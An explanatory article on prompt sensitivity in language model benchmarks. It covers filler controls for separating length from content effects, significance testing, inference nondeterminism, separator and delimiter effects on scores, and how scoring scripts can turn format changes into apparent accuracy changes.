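# How irrelevant prompt changes alter language model outputs, and how to separate the effect of length from the effect of content

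## What counts as an irrelevant change, and what adding text changes

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. Researchers usually measure how good a model is at something by giving it a fixed set of questions and counting the right answers. That count depends partly on details of the prompt that ought to make no difference. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) gives the examples of word choice, the template and small spelling errors. Prompt sensitivity is the usual name for a change in a model's output or score when somebody alters the prompt without altering the task. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing only the layout moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

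Adding text is more complicated than changing the layout because it lengthens the prompt as well as changing its content. Here are four versions of a question from an imaginary multiple-choice test.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Bare | Question: Ana borrows a library book on 20 March for 21 days. When is it due? (A) 9 April (B) 10 April (C) 11 April (D) 21 April. Answer: |
| Another separator | Question - Ana borrows a library book on 20 March for 21 days. When is it due? (A) 9 April (B) 10 April (C) 11 April (D) 21 April. Answer - |
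| Hint | Count forward from the day of borrowing, and remember that March has 31 days. *(then the bare prompt)* |
| Filler | The reading room has tall windows, and the chairs near them have green cushions. *(then the bare prompt)* |

The right answer is (B) every time. Here, a change is irrelevant if it neither alters the right answer nor helps in finding it. The dash and the green cushions meet both conditions, but the hint doesn't, because it helps with the length of March, which a careless solver gets wrong. Relevance depends on the task. Capital letters have no bearing on due dates, but they matter in a question about how to capitalize a title. Some irrelevant text also looks like evidence, such as a sentence about Ben, who borrowed a book on 22 March, in a question about Ana's due date. Text like this is competing text, and it can mislead a model in ways that have little to do with length.

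Suppose a model does better with the hint than without it. The advice may have helped, but the hint also added fourteen words before the question, and perhaps any fourteen words would have had the same effect.

### What the model does with a prompt

Prompt length means the number of tokens, which are the words or parts of words a model processes. The hint and the filler above have fourteen words each, but their token counts may differ. An experimenter who wants equal lengths has to count tokens with the tested model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

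The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. A mechanism called attention lets the model use information from earlier tokens as it processes each token. The weights in standard attention sum to one, so every extra token that the model can attend to takes some weight, however little, from the rest.

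Each token also has a position number, which the model uses to determine order and distance. If filler goes before the entire original prompt, every later token gets a higher number, but the distances between those tokens stay the same. If the filler goes between "20 March" and "When is it due?", it also increases the distance between the evidence and the question.

Experimenters rarely write each prompt by hand, and instead use a prompt template, a fixed frame with slots. In Sclar and colleagues' scheme, a template consists of field names ("Question"), separators (": "), spacing, and a placeholder for each item's text. The full prompt contains an instruction, some demonstrations (solved examples in the same format, also called few-shot examples), and then the question to solve, with its answer slot empty.

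Two common ways to score the result are exact prefix matching and probability ranking. In exact prefix matching, the model generates an answer and a script checks whether it begins with the expected string. In probability ranking, the script picks whichever valid option the model gives the highest probability, so no generated answer is needed. The two methods can disagree. Suppose the expected answer is "(B)", and the model gives 45% to "The" as the next token, 30% to "(B)" and less to the other letters. It will write "The book is due on 10 April", which prefix matching marks wrong, while probability ranking picks "(B)" and marks it right. A prompt change can therefore alter the form of an answer, and with it the score, without changing how the model ranks the options.

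### Splitting an effect in two

Adding a sentence to a prompt can change at least four things at once. It raises the token count, moves the question later and possibly farther from its evidence, changes the prompt's form (for instance, from a lone question to a paragraph followed by a question), and may add new information. The hint changes all four. Filler with the same token count, in the same place and in a similar style, changes only the first three, so researchers use it as a length-matched control.

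With three conditions there are three differences to take:

- total effect = score(text) − score(bare)
- length effect = score(filler) − score(bare)
- content effect = score(text) − score(filler)

"Text" is the text being tested, which here is the hint. The length effect and the content effect add up to the total effect because score(filler) cancels.

This method can mislead, as an invented example shows. A model answers 500 questions and gets 60% right with the bare prompt and 66% with the hint. It gets 65% right with one experimenter's filler and 58% with another's, although both fillers have the same number of tokens.

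| Filler (invented figures) | Total effect | Length effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 65% | +6 | +5 | +1 |
| Second, 58% | +6 | −2 | +8 |

The first experimenter reports that the hint's advice was nearly worthless and that almost any text would have done. The second reports that the advice was worth eight points and had to make up for a slight harm from the extra text. Both did the arithmetic correctly! The bare prompt, the hint and the model are the same in both rows, so the split depends on the filler. And since the two fillers are equally long, the seven points between them can't come from token count. "Length effect" is therefore a slightly generous name for the difference, which takes in everything else that a particular filler does to the model. (How to choose a filler is a problem of its own.)

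The sum is also an identity that holds for any three numbers, so it gives no reason to think that length and content act separately inside the model. Fourteen tokens of advice might disturb a model less than fourteen tokens of filler about furniture, and subtracting the filler score would then count that difference as a benefit of the advice.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) provides a real example. Huang had a model write a "skill", a file of reusable instructions, for each of four kinds of data-science work. The control was a guide to setting up office supplies, with the same wrapper and style of organization as the skill and a token count within 1% of it. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the pass rate was 68.3% with the task prompt alone, 66.9% with the office-supply guide and 67.5% with the real skill. That gives a length effect of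 −1.4 points and a content effect of +0.6, for a total of −0.8. Without the control, the total would have suggested that the generated advice was slightly harmful, but the comparison suggests that the slight harm came from the extra text instead. All three differences are small enough to be chance, though, and Huang treats them that way.

### Telling an effect from luck

Scores alone are a poor way to judge whether a difference is due to chance, because they don't show how many answers changed. In the invented example, the model got 300 questions right with the bare prompt and 330 with the hint. Suppose the hint corrected 50 wrong answers and made 20 correct ones wrong. Suppose also that its gain of 5 over the first filler came from correcting 30 answers and making 25 wrong.

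McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only those changed answers. Questions that both conditions get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about a difference between them. Let b be the number that only the first condition gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. In the version with a continuity correction, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) sets out, the statistic is

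χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above about 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Comparing the hint with the bare prompt gives 29² / 70, or 12.0. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would turn up about once in two thousand tries. Comparing the hint with the first filler gives 4² / 55, or 0.29, and a split at least that uneven would turn up more than half the time. An exact version of the test treats each changed answer as a fair coin toss and computes the probability of a count at least that uneven. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare two models on Yiddish. It is the better choice when few answers change, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, uses it when fewer than 25 answers change.

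The model answered 40 more questions correctly with the hint than with the second filler. The invented figures don't include how many answers changed in each direction, but the model got 170 questions wrong with the hint and 210 with the filler, so at most 380 answers can have changed. Even at that maximum, 39² / 380 is 4.0, so the content effect is significant. The choice of filler can therefore determine whether the content effect is significant, as well as its size.

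A non-significant result also doesn't show that the content effect is zero. With 30 answers corrected and 25 spoiled out of 500, the 95% interval for the content effect runs from roughly −2 to +4 points, and 4 points would be most of the total effect.

Using the same questions in both conditions makes the test more powerful. If the bare prompt and the hint had been tested on different sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would have been about 3 points, and a 6-point gain would have been barely significant. With the same questions, the standard error is about 1.7 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect of pairing scores by question for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, two scores must differ by 11 points to be significant without pairing, and by 8 points with it. Pairing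 the scores and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. This doesn't quite hold in experiments like Huang's, where the 504 trials come from nine models facing the same 56 tasks. Huang also computes intervals by resampling whole tasks, and these lead to the same conclusion.

### Identical prompts, different answers

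A model can also give different answers to exactly the same prompt. Often this is deliberate, since the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

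*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives the best account of why the same prompt can produce different outputs. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because it doesn't keep enough digits to record the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A model's forward pass involves an enormous number of such sums. A server that handles many users computes their requests together in batches, and the routines that do the sums may order them differently depending on the batch size, which varies with who else is using the server.

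Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model (Qwen3-235B) at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other 8 with "New York City". After the lab replaced the routines with ones whose order of summation doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

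Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to parallel threads on the graphics chip and how the chip schedules them. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gives identical results to the last bit even though it uses parallel threads. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also calls the thread explanation incomplete. The experiment with the replaced routines seems to me hard to dispute, but both sides agree that rounding is the underlying cause.

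Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the two answers diverged from that token on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, across several models and chips, the variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

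How much a score varies depends a lot on the test. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, or nearly three problems. On the larger MATH500 set, it was 1.04 points. They varied these settings on purpose, so an experimenter who keeps to one setup should see less variation.

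When a model finds two answers almost equally likely, almost any disturbance will change which one it gives, such as a rounding error or a dash in place of a colon. Before attributing a change to the dash, researchers need to know how often the answer changes when they rerun the prompt with the original colon.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, compared the variation from rerunning a prompt with the variation from rewriting it. They gave three models 150 tasks that call for a correctly formed software command. Over ten identical runs at temperature 0, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks changed outcome at least once. They then tried four harmless rewrites, such as collapsing the whitespace or putting labels around the request. Average scores hardly changed, but the set of tasks that passed did. According to the abstract, rewrites caused 11 to 58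 times as much variation as reruns.

That ratio is much too high because it divides a standard deviation across single tasks by a standard deviation across whole scores, which is about twelve times smaller because each score averages 150 tasks. The appendix has task-level figures for the reruns, which allow a fairer comparison. For the smaller Llama model, the typical rewrite changed the outcome of about 2.7% of tasks, compared with 0.3% or less for a rerun. For Gemini, it was about 3.4% compared with 1.2%. For the larger Llama model, both were about 1%, so rewriting the prompt had no more effect than rerunning it, and the paper's qualitative claim holds only for the other two models.

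Measuring the baseline is simple but takes repeated runs. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) suggests ten or more runs on fixed inputs before judging any change. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting in images, used three runs per model and condition and got a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 points. With that much variation, two single runs must differ by about 1.9 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. The 5-point length effect in the invented example would exceed that threshold, but the 1-point content effect would not. *ReJump* (2025) instead divides the standard deviation across prompt wordings by the standard deviation across random seeds, so a value near 1 means that rewording the prompt changes the results no more than chance does.

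Temperature 0 isn't always available. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) compared eight frontier models at the providers' default settings because the interfaces shared no equivalent temperature control. When they repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments, about three quarters of the themes in one answer had no match in the next. This task is much more open-ended than a multiple-choice test, but an experimenter who changed the prompt between two such runs could easily have attributed the difference to the prompt.

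Reruns show how much a score varies on these 500 questions, but Wang points out that they don't show how much it would vary with a different 500. McNemar's test on single runs accounts for both kinds of variation, but it can't separate answers that the new text changed from answers that would have changed anyway. Comparing two runs of the bare prompt helps separate them. Suppose the second run corrects 27 answers and spoils 26. Then the differences between the hint and the first filler, 30 answers in one direction and 25 in the other, are about what one gets from changing nothing. If the second run changes only three answers, the hint and the filler really do lead the model to different answers on about fifty questions, even though their scores are one point apart.

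## Changing separators, spacing and capital letters

Deleting the colons from a prompt keeps the content the same and changes the length by a few tokens at most, so any change in score beyond the usual variation between reruns has to come from the layout. Most work on this effect, called format sensitivity, starts from the experiments that Sclar and colleagues published in 2023.

In one of their tasks, the model reads a short passage and has to classify the stereotype in it as one about gender, profession, race or religion. The table shows the end of a prompt for this task in two formats, with an invented passage (⏎ stands for a line break).

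| | With colons | Without colons |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | passage:The plumber turned up late again.⏎ answer: | passage The plumber turned up late again.⏎ answer |
| Accuracy by probability ranking | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy by exact prefix matching | 61.2% | 33.2% |

The scores appear to come from LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, given one demonstration, since the paper's opening figure uses that model on the same task. Removing the colons raised accuracy by 78 points under one scoring method and lowered it by 28 points under the other, so such gaps clearly depend partly on the scoring method. A model with a score of 4.3% almost always ranked a wrong answer first, whereas random guessing among four answers would score about 25%.

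### How FormatSpread searches for the best and worst formats

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar to generate formats. Its rules set the separator and capitalization for each field name and join the fields together, for instance with a comma or a line break. They also number the items of a list, so "Option (A)" can become "Option [1]" or "Option ii.".

Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same field names, ignoring capitalization. "Question: " can become "QUESTION - " but not "Query: ", because a synonym might alter the meaning. Some restrictions keep the formats plausible. For example, separators that match in the original must change together, and if the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction must use the new labels.

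The researchers applied the grammar to 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks with written instructions. Of these, 34 were classification tasks and 19 were multiple-choice. Within each task they kept the demonstrations and their order fixed, so only the format varied.

The spread is the best score minus the worst over a set of equivalent formats. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 examples each would take 320,000 answers per task, and most of the work would go into formats that are neither the best nor the worst. Sclar and colleagues' search program, FormatSpread, handles this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each format, the program turns the answers so far into a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy:

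accuracy ~ Beta(α + right answers, β + wrong answers)

Here α and β represent an initial guess based on the accuracy of the task's original format. In each round, the program draws a random number from every format's distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new examples (20 in the comparison below). A format with low accuracy so far seldom gets the highest draw, so it uses little of the budget. A format with few tests still has a wide distribution, so it can still get the highest draw. Halfway through the budget, the program starts testing the format with the lowest draw instead.

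This method, Thompson sampling, came within 1 point of the true spread with a budget of 51,200 answers, or 160 per format. Dividing the budget equally among the formats came within 4 points, and another bandit method came within 11.

### Typical and extreme spreads

With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of demonstrations. The 76-point gap on LLaMA-2-13B that made the paper well known is an extreme case.

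Chance accounts for some of the typical spread between formats. Suppose ten formats are equally accurate in the long run, but switching between any two changes whether the model is right on a fifth of 1,000 test questions. Their best and worst scores would differ by about 3 points on average. That is a fair part of a 7.5-point spread, but far too little to explain a 76-point one.

Spread also depends on how many formats are tried, because adding a format can widen the range but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would increase the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. When they searched 320 formats with one demonstration, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, larger than the headline figure. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

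The researchers tested GPT-3.5 with prefix matching, which usually produces larger spreads than ranking, because its interface didn't give the probabilities that ranking needs. On the other models, prefix matching gave median spreads of 12 to 28 points with only ten formats. GPT-3.5 was therefore a good deal steadier than the open models, although a quarter of its tasks still had a spread of almost 15 points or more.

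Longer prompts weren't noticeably more sensitive. Across all models, the correlation between a task's average prompt length and its spread was −0.02 with probability ranking and 0.23 with prefix matching.

Sclar and colleagues tested 500 formats on each of 31 tasks with LLaMA-2-7B. On 43% of the tasks, at least two separators gave clearly different results, meaning that the middle halves of their scores didn't overlap. For capital letters, this happened on only 3% of tasks. Changing capitals can still affect scores, but in no consistent direction. In the paper's examples, which also appear to come from LLaMA-2-7B, putting "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4% on one task, while putting "Passage" and "Answer" in full capitals raised it from 37.2% to 44.1% on another. Spacing can matter more than separators or capitals. Deleting the space after each double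 colon raised accuracy by 19.8 points on a task with the fields "input" and "output".

How well a format works on one model barely predicts how well it works on another. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time and on Falcon-7B 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many pairs of formats are nearly tied, so noise alone would keep these figures well below 100%. But noise less easily explains why the ranking of two models changes with the format. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least 2 points in a different format, and in 76% of those reversals both results were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of scores over several formats when comparing models.

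### One character between the demonstrations

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the delimiter, the character that separates one demonstration from the next. They tried the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. With "#" as the delimiter, only that character separates the answer in one demonstration from the following question.

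They tested four open instruction-tuned models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers academic subjects from history to mathematics, ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, and CommonsenseQA. The spreads over the 30 delimiters, in percentage points, were:

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
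| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

(The paper's summary gives 23.5 for Qwen on MMLU, but its full results include a lower score, with the dollar sign.)

The larger Llama model scored higher on average than the smaller one, but its scores were no more stable overall. The abstract's claim that this brittleness is pervasive fits MMLU much better than ARC-Challenge, where two of the four models were hardly affected.

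The spread between the best and worst delimiters doesn't show how many delimiters lower the score. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored 65.0% with the question mark and between 79.0% and 81.4% with the other 29 delimiters, so only one unusual character did harm. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 69.7% with the usual line break and between 59.2% and 61.8% with the rest, so every other delimiter lowered the score by about 8 points or more. A user who always puts demonstrations on separate lines would see neither drop.

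Some of the 30 characters probably also carry meaning. A question mark after a demonstration's answer could easily read as doubt about the answer, and an exclamation mark as emphasis. Su and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and benchmark, including just one with GPT-4o, on MMLU. The question mark was the worst delimiter in six of the 13, and the exclamation mark was the best in six. That these meanings explain the results is only a guess, and GPT-4o doesn't fit it well, since the exclamation mark gave that model its third-lowest score.

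GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, from 33.0% with the question mark to 78.6% with "@". This 45.6-point spread isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because Su and colleagues had to extract GPT-4o's answers from generated text but scored the open models by log probabilities. They recommend the line break and the exclamation mark as generally good delimiters, but on GPT-4o these scored 67.1% and 61.0%, both below the average of 69.3%.

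The abstract also states that a change of delimiter can put any model in the lead, but on MMLU Llama-3.1-8B can lead the other two smaller models only if each model gets its own delimiter. For instance, it leads with line breaks for Llama (52.0%), "#" for Qwen (41.5%) and "?" for Gemma (30.8%). If all three get the same delimiter, Qwen comes first with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five. A comparison can therefore get the order of Qwen and Gemma wrong even if nobody chose the delimiter to favor one of them.

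Separators matter most where the model depends on the demonstrations. Su and colleagues took Banking77, a set of customer questions to sort by topic, and replaced the topic names with codes such as "class_00", so the model could learn what the codes meant only from the demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the demonstrations. Adding more demonstrations, up to ten, didn't remove the effect.

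#### Naming the delimiter

As a remedy, Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying that the multiple-choice questions were "separated by" the character being used. They tried this on the two Llama models and Qwen. Each model's average score across all delimiters rose on every benchmark, by 1.5 to 27.9 points.

A higher average does not necessarily mean that the scores are closer together, so it does not by itself establish the gain in robustness that the paper describes. In the full results in the appendix, the spread narrowed in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and widened in the other four. On CommonsenseQA, it fell from 40.0 to 17.9 points for Llama-3.1-70B but rose from 29.1 to 46.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, the spread changed by less than one point for both Llama models.

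Another reason to doubt that naming the delimiter caused the gains is that the new line also states that questions with answers will follow. In MMLU prompts, it replaced an existing introductory line, and the Llama models gained only about 3 points on average. In CommonsenseQA prompts, where the setup instructions add the line without replacing anything, they gained more than 25. The added line raised Llama-3.1-8B from 50.9% to 72.7% even when the delimiter was a line break, which hardly needs explaining. The experiment lacked a control line of equal length that announced the questions without naming the delimiter, so it can't separate the two effects.

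### Why layout affects the answer

Tokenization probably explains part of this effect, since a tokenizer may represent "Answer" and "ANSWER" by quite different tokens. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* compares how far several kinds of edit move a model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes for the prompt at each layer. On open-ended instructions with Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved it furthest. Stray spaces, flipped capitals and extra punctuation came next, and replacing words with synonyms moved it least. A synonym is a bigger change to a human reader than a doubled space, but it leaves most of the tokens intact.

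A prompt's layout detectably changes the model's internal state. Sclar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of ten formats a prompt used from LLaMA-2-7B's final hidden state. It was right at least 98% of the time on each of the 31 tasks they analysed. Tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart tended to have larger performance spreads across formats (a moderate correlation of 0.42).

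Su and colleagues instead studied attention, using a task in which the prompt lists keys with their values and the model has to look up one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. They scored the correct key by feature ablation, which removes a piece of the input and measures how the output changes. The score was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces, which they take as evidence that a good delimiter directs attention to the right part of the prompt. But the score measures how much the answer depends on the key. A model that looks up the right key more often will naturally depend on it more, so the higher score doesn't quite explain the improvement.

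The most general account comes from *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, which treats a model as a mathematical function. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the model gives to the right next token y. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a straight line near a given point, so for a small difference between the two states

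log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇ measures how fast the log probability changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, which gives

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If either the distance between the two prompts' hidden states or the gradient were close to zero, the prompts would have to give nearly the same probability. In Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance starts near 0 in the first layers and grows to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrinks over the same layers, but the product of the two still rises. The paper contrasts this with an image classifier, which moves pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. Language models move prompts with the same meaning further apart, and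 the paper attributes their sensitivity to this.

A high upper bound allows a large change but does not guarantee one. If the gradient had length 0.05 and the two hidden states were 70 apart, the bound would be 3.5, so one prompt could make the right answer up to 33 times as probable as the other. But if the hidden state moved at a right angle to the gradient, the estimated change would be zero. A distance of 70 may also be too great for a straight-line approximation, and the paper acknowledges that the approximation introduces errors. The bound does rise with PromptSensiScore, an existing index of sensitivity, within each of four model families, although each family has only two or three models. Forcing the two hidden states to be equal at one layer also reduced sensitivity, but this is largely to be expected because the experiment removed the difference directly.

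More surprisingly, the same paper found that the prompt template accounted for much more of the variation in logits than the question did in nine of eleven models. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) The exceptions were the small and medium versions of GPT-2. The experiment combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several benchmarks, and none of the models had more than 4 billion parameters.

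The analysis doesn't show that templates affect which answer the model picks more than questions do. A template that ends in "Answer:" may raise the logits of A, B, C and D by 3 each. This wouldn't change their ranking, but the analysis would count the whole shift as an effect of the template. The templates also differ in wording, so the result doesn't reflect layout alone.

### What spread leaves out

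If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly under each of two formats, but none correctly under both, the spread in accuracy is zero even though the format determines whether each answer is correct. Chen and colleagues' harmless rewrites had a mild form of this effect.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, uses an index that catches such cases. Let s(j, l) be the score on question j with template l, let s̄(j) be the average over all k templates for that question, and let m be the number of questions. Then

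local variance = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/k) Σₗ (s(j, l) − s̄(j))²

If answers are either right or wrong, a question that the model gets right with a share p of the templates contributes p(1 − p). A question it gets right with eight templates out of ten contributes 0.16. The maximum is 0.25, when the model gets the question right with half the templates, as it does for every question in the imaginary example. Questions that the model always gets wrong contribute nothing, which makes a weak model look steady, so Sadrieh mainly uses a version restricted to questions that the model gets right with at least one template.

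A companion measure compares the spread with what happens on single questions:

interaction fraction = 1 − spread / (average gap between best and worst score on the same question)

It is 0 if the same templates are best and worst on every question, and approaches 1 if the best template differs from question to question. In the imaginary example it is exactly 1.

Sadrieh measured how much of the sensitivity on individual questions disappears when one looks only at the best and worst template overall, using 11 datasets and models trained from Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. The average was 54%, ranging from 40.5% for Qwen3-8B to 65.6% for Qwen3-0.6B. On HellaSwag, a set of sentence completions, it was only about 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question. A high value is partly a product of the method, because adding templates can widen the gap on a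 single question but never narrow it, and variation between reruns widens it too.

### Training a model to ignore the format

Training a model on many formats might stop it from reacting to them. Su and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on ordinary instruction data with random delimiters in the chat template, and concluded that it didn't help. But their results don't really test this, because the same model fine-tuned with the normal line break had a spread of only 1.2 points on MMLU, which left hardly any sensitivity to remove. With random delimiters, the spread was 2.2 points.

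Sadrieh's thesis is a more thorough attempt. Sadrieh trained four models from 2024 or 2025 on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets of kinds not used in training. The thesis compares simple training on many templates with more elaborate methods, including one that penalizes a model when its output probabilities differ between templates.

Sadrieh's own methods work on the gradients, which in training determine how to adjust each parameter of the model. Normal training averages the gradients from all templates. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging lost about a fifth of the gradients' magnitude. (The 57% sounds worse than it is. If four templates chose their directions by coin toss, there would be a conflict on 88% of the parameters.)

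A method called Prompt-TIES deals with these conflicts in three steps. It discards the smallest fifth of each template's gradient values, finds the direction with the greater total magnitude for each parameter, and averages only the values in that direction. Prompt-DARE does the same except that it discards values at random and scales up the rest.

On the two small models, where Sadrieh trained all the parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance on individual questions with little loss of accuracy. The other methods improved average accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variance. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters and doesn't claim the same benefit. The templates differ in wording and structure as well as layout, so we don't know how a missing colon alone would affect the trained models.

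## Whether the variation lies in the answers or in the scoring

A prompt change can lower a score by altering only the form of an answer, as in the library-book example, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model chose a different answer.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested whether rewording an instruction changes which model performs best. They covered 39 tasks and 20 models, with about 6.5 million answers. Most of the work used 16 open models with at most 15 billion parameters, and a smaller test used four OpenAI models. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the original instruction and annotators removed the faulty versions, leaving about 200 paraphrases per task.

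To see whether the instructions agreed on a ranking, they computed Kendall's W. If m instructions each rank n models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks, and R̄ is the average of those sums, then

W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if every instruction gives the same ranking of models and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks such as writing a word without a given letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. One model ranked first of 11 on a BIG-bench Hard task under one instruction and ninth under another, but that was the most extreme pair among many thousands, so W is a better guide to how much rankings usually change.

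Some of the scores behind these rankings look odd. One LMENTRY question has the form *Which word is a rhyme for "moon", "spoon" or "chair"?* (the words are invented here). Replacing the comma after "moon" with a colon raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, from 8% to 85%. Guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so at 8% the model must mostly have written something that the scoring script didn't accept. The version with the comma can also be read as a request for a word that rhymes with any of the three, so "June" would be a sensible reply.

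Putting quotation marks around the two words raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 4% to 70% on a question about which word is longer. Without them, "Compare the length of train and caterpillar" could refer to the physical length of a train and a caterpillar. So a few of these edits arguably changed the question, in which case the model was right to respond differently.

The contrast between the two benchmarks also suggests that the form of the answers matters. On BIG-bench Hard, a script checked for an exact match with the expected string, which Mizrahi and colleagues call "somewhat strict". The models did so badly on this benchmark that they added an example of the expected answer format to every instruction. The lowest W on BIG-bench Hard is above the highest on LMENTRY, but the tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint.

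### How a correct answer gets marked wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from this kind of scoring. Two of their prompt templates show how this can happen. The examples below use those templates with the question about Ana's library book, where the right answer is (B). The outputs are invented.

| End of the prompt | Model's output | Script that looks for "answer is" and a letter | Human reader |
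|---|---|---|---|
| Express your choice as: 'The answer is [choice].' | The answer is B. | Right | Right |
| Please respond with 'Option [choice]'. | Option B | Wrong | Right |

Suppose the model picks the right option on the same 80 of 100 questions with both templates, and always uses the format the prompt asks for. The script reports 80% for one template and 0% for the other, a spread of 80 points, even though the model's choices never changed.

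Scripts often have a fallback for such cases. According to *ABCD* (2026), the script for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options, first looks for "answer is" and, if that fails, takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone. This fallback would extract "B" from "Option B", but "I" from "Option B, because I counted the days".

Real results show the same pattern. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a study of differently formatted prompts, counts unreadable answers as wrong and reports each model's spread in accuracy and in the share of answers the script could read. The accuracy and readability spreads were 76 and 97 points for Phi-4, 55 and 74 for Gemma-2-9B, and 22 and 28 for Mistral-7B. For all three models, the accuracy spread is roughly three quarters of the readability spread. This would happen if the models got about three quarters of their readable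 answers right in every format, and their accuracy varied only because the share of readable answers did.

The scoring rule can affect a model's score as much as the prompt does. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the same outputs from a cybersecurity model scored 0.3% when they had to equal the expected string and 80.0% when they only had to begin with it.

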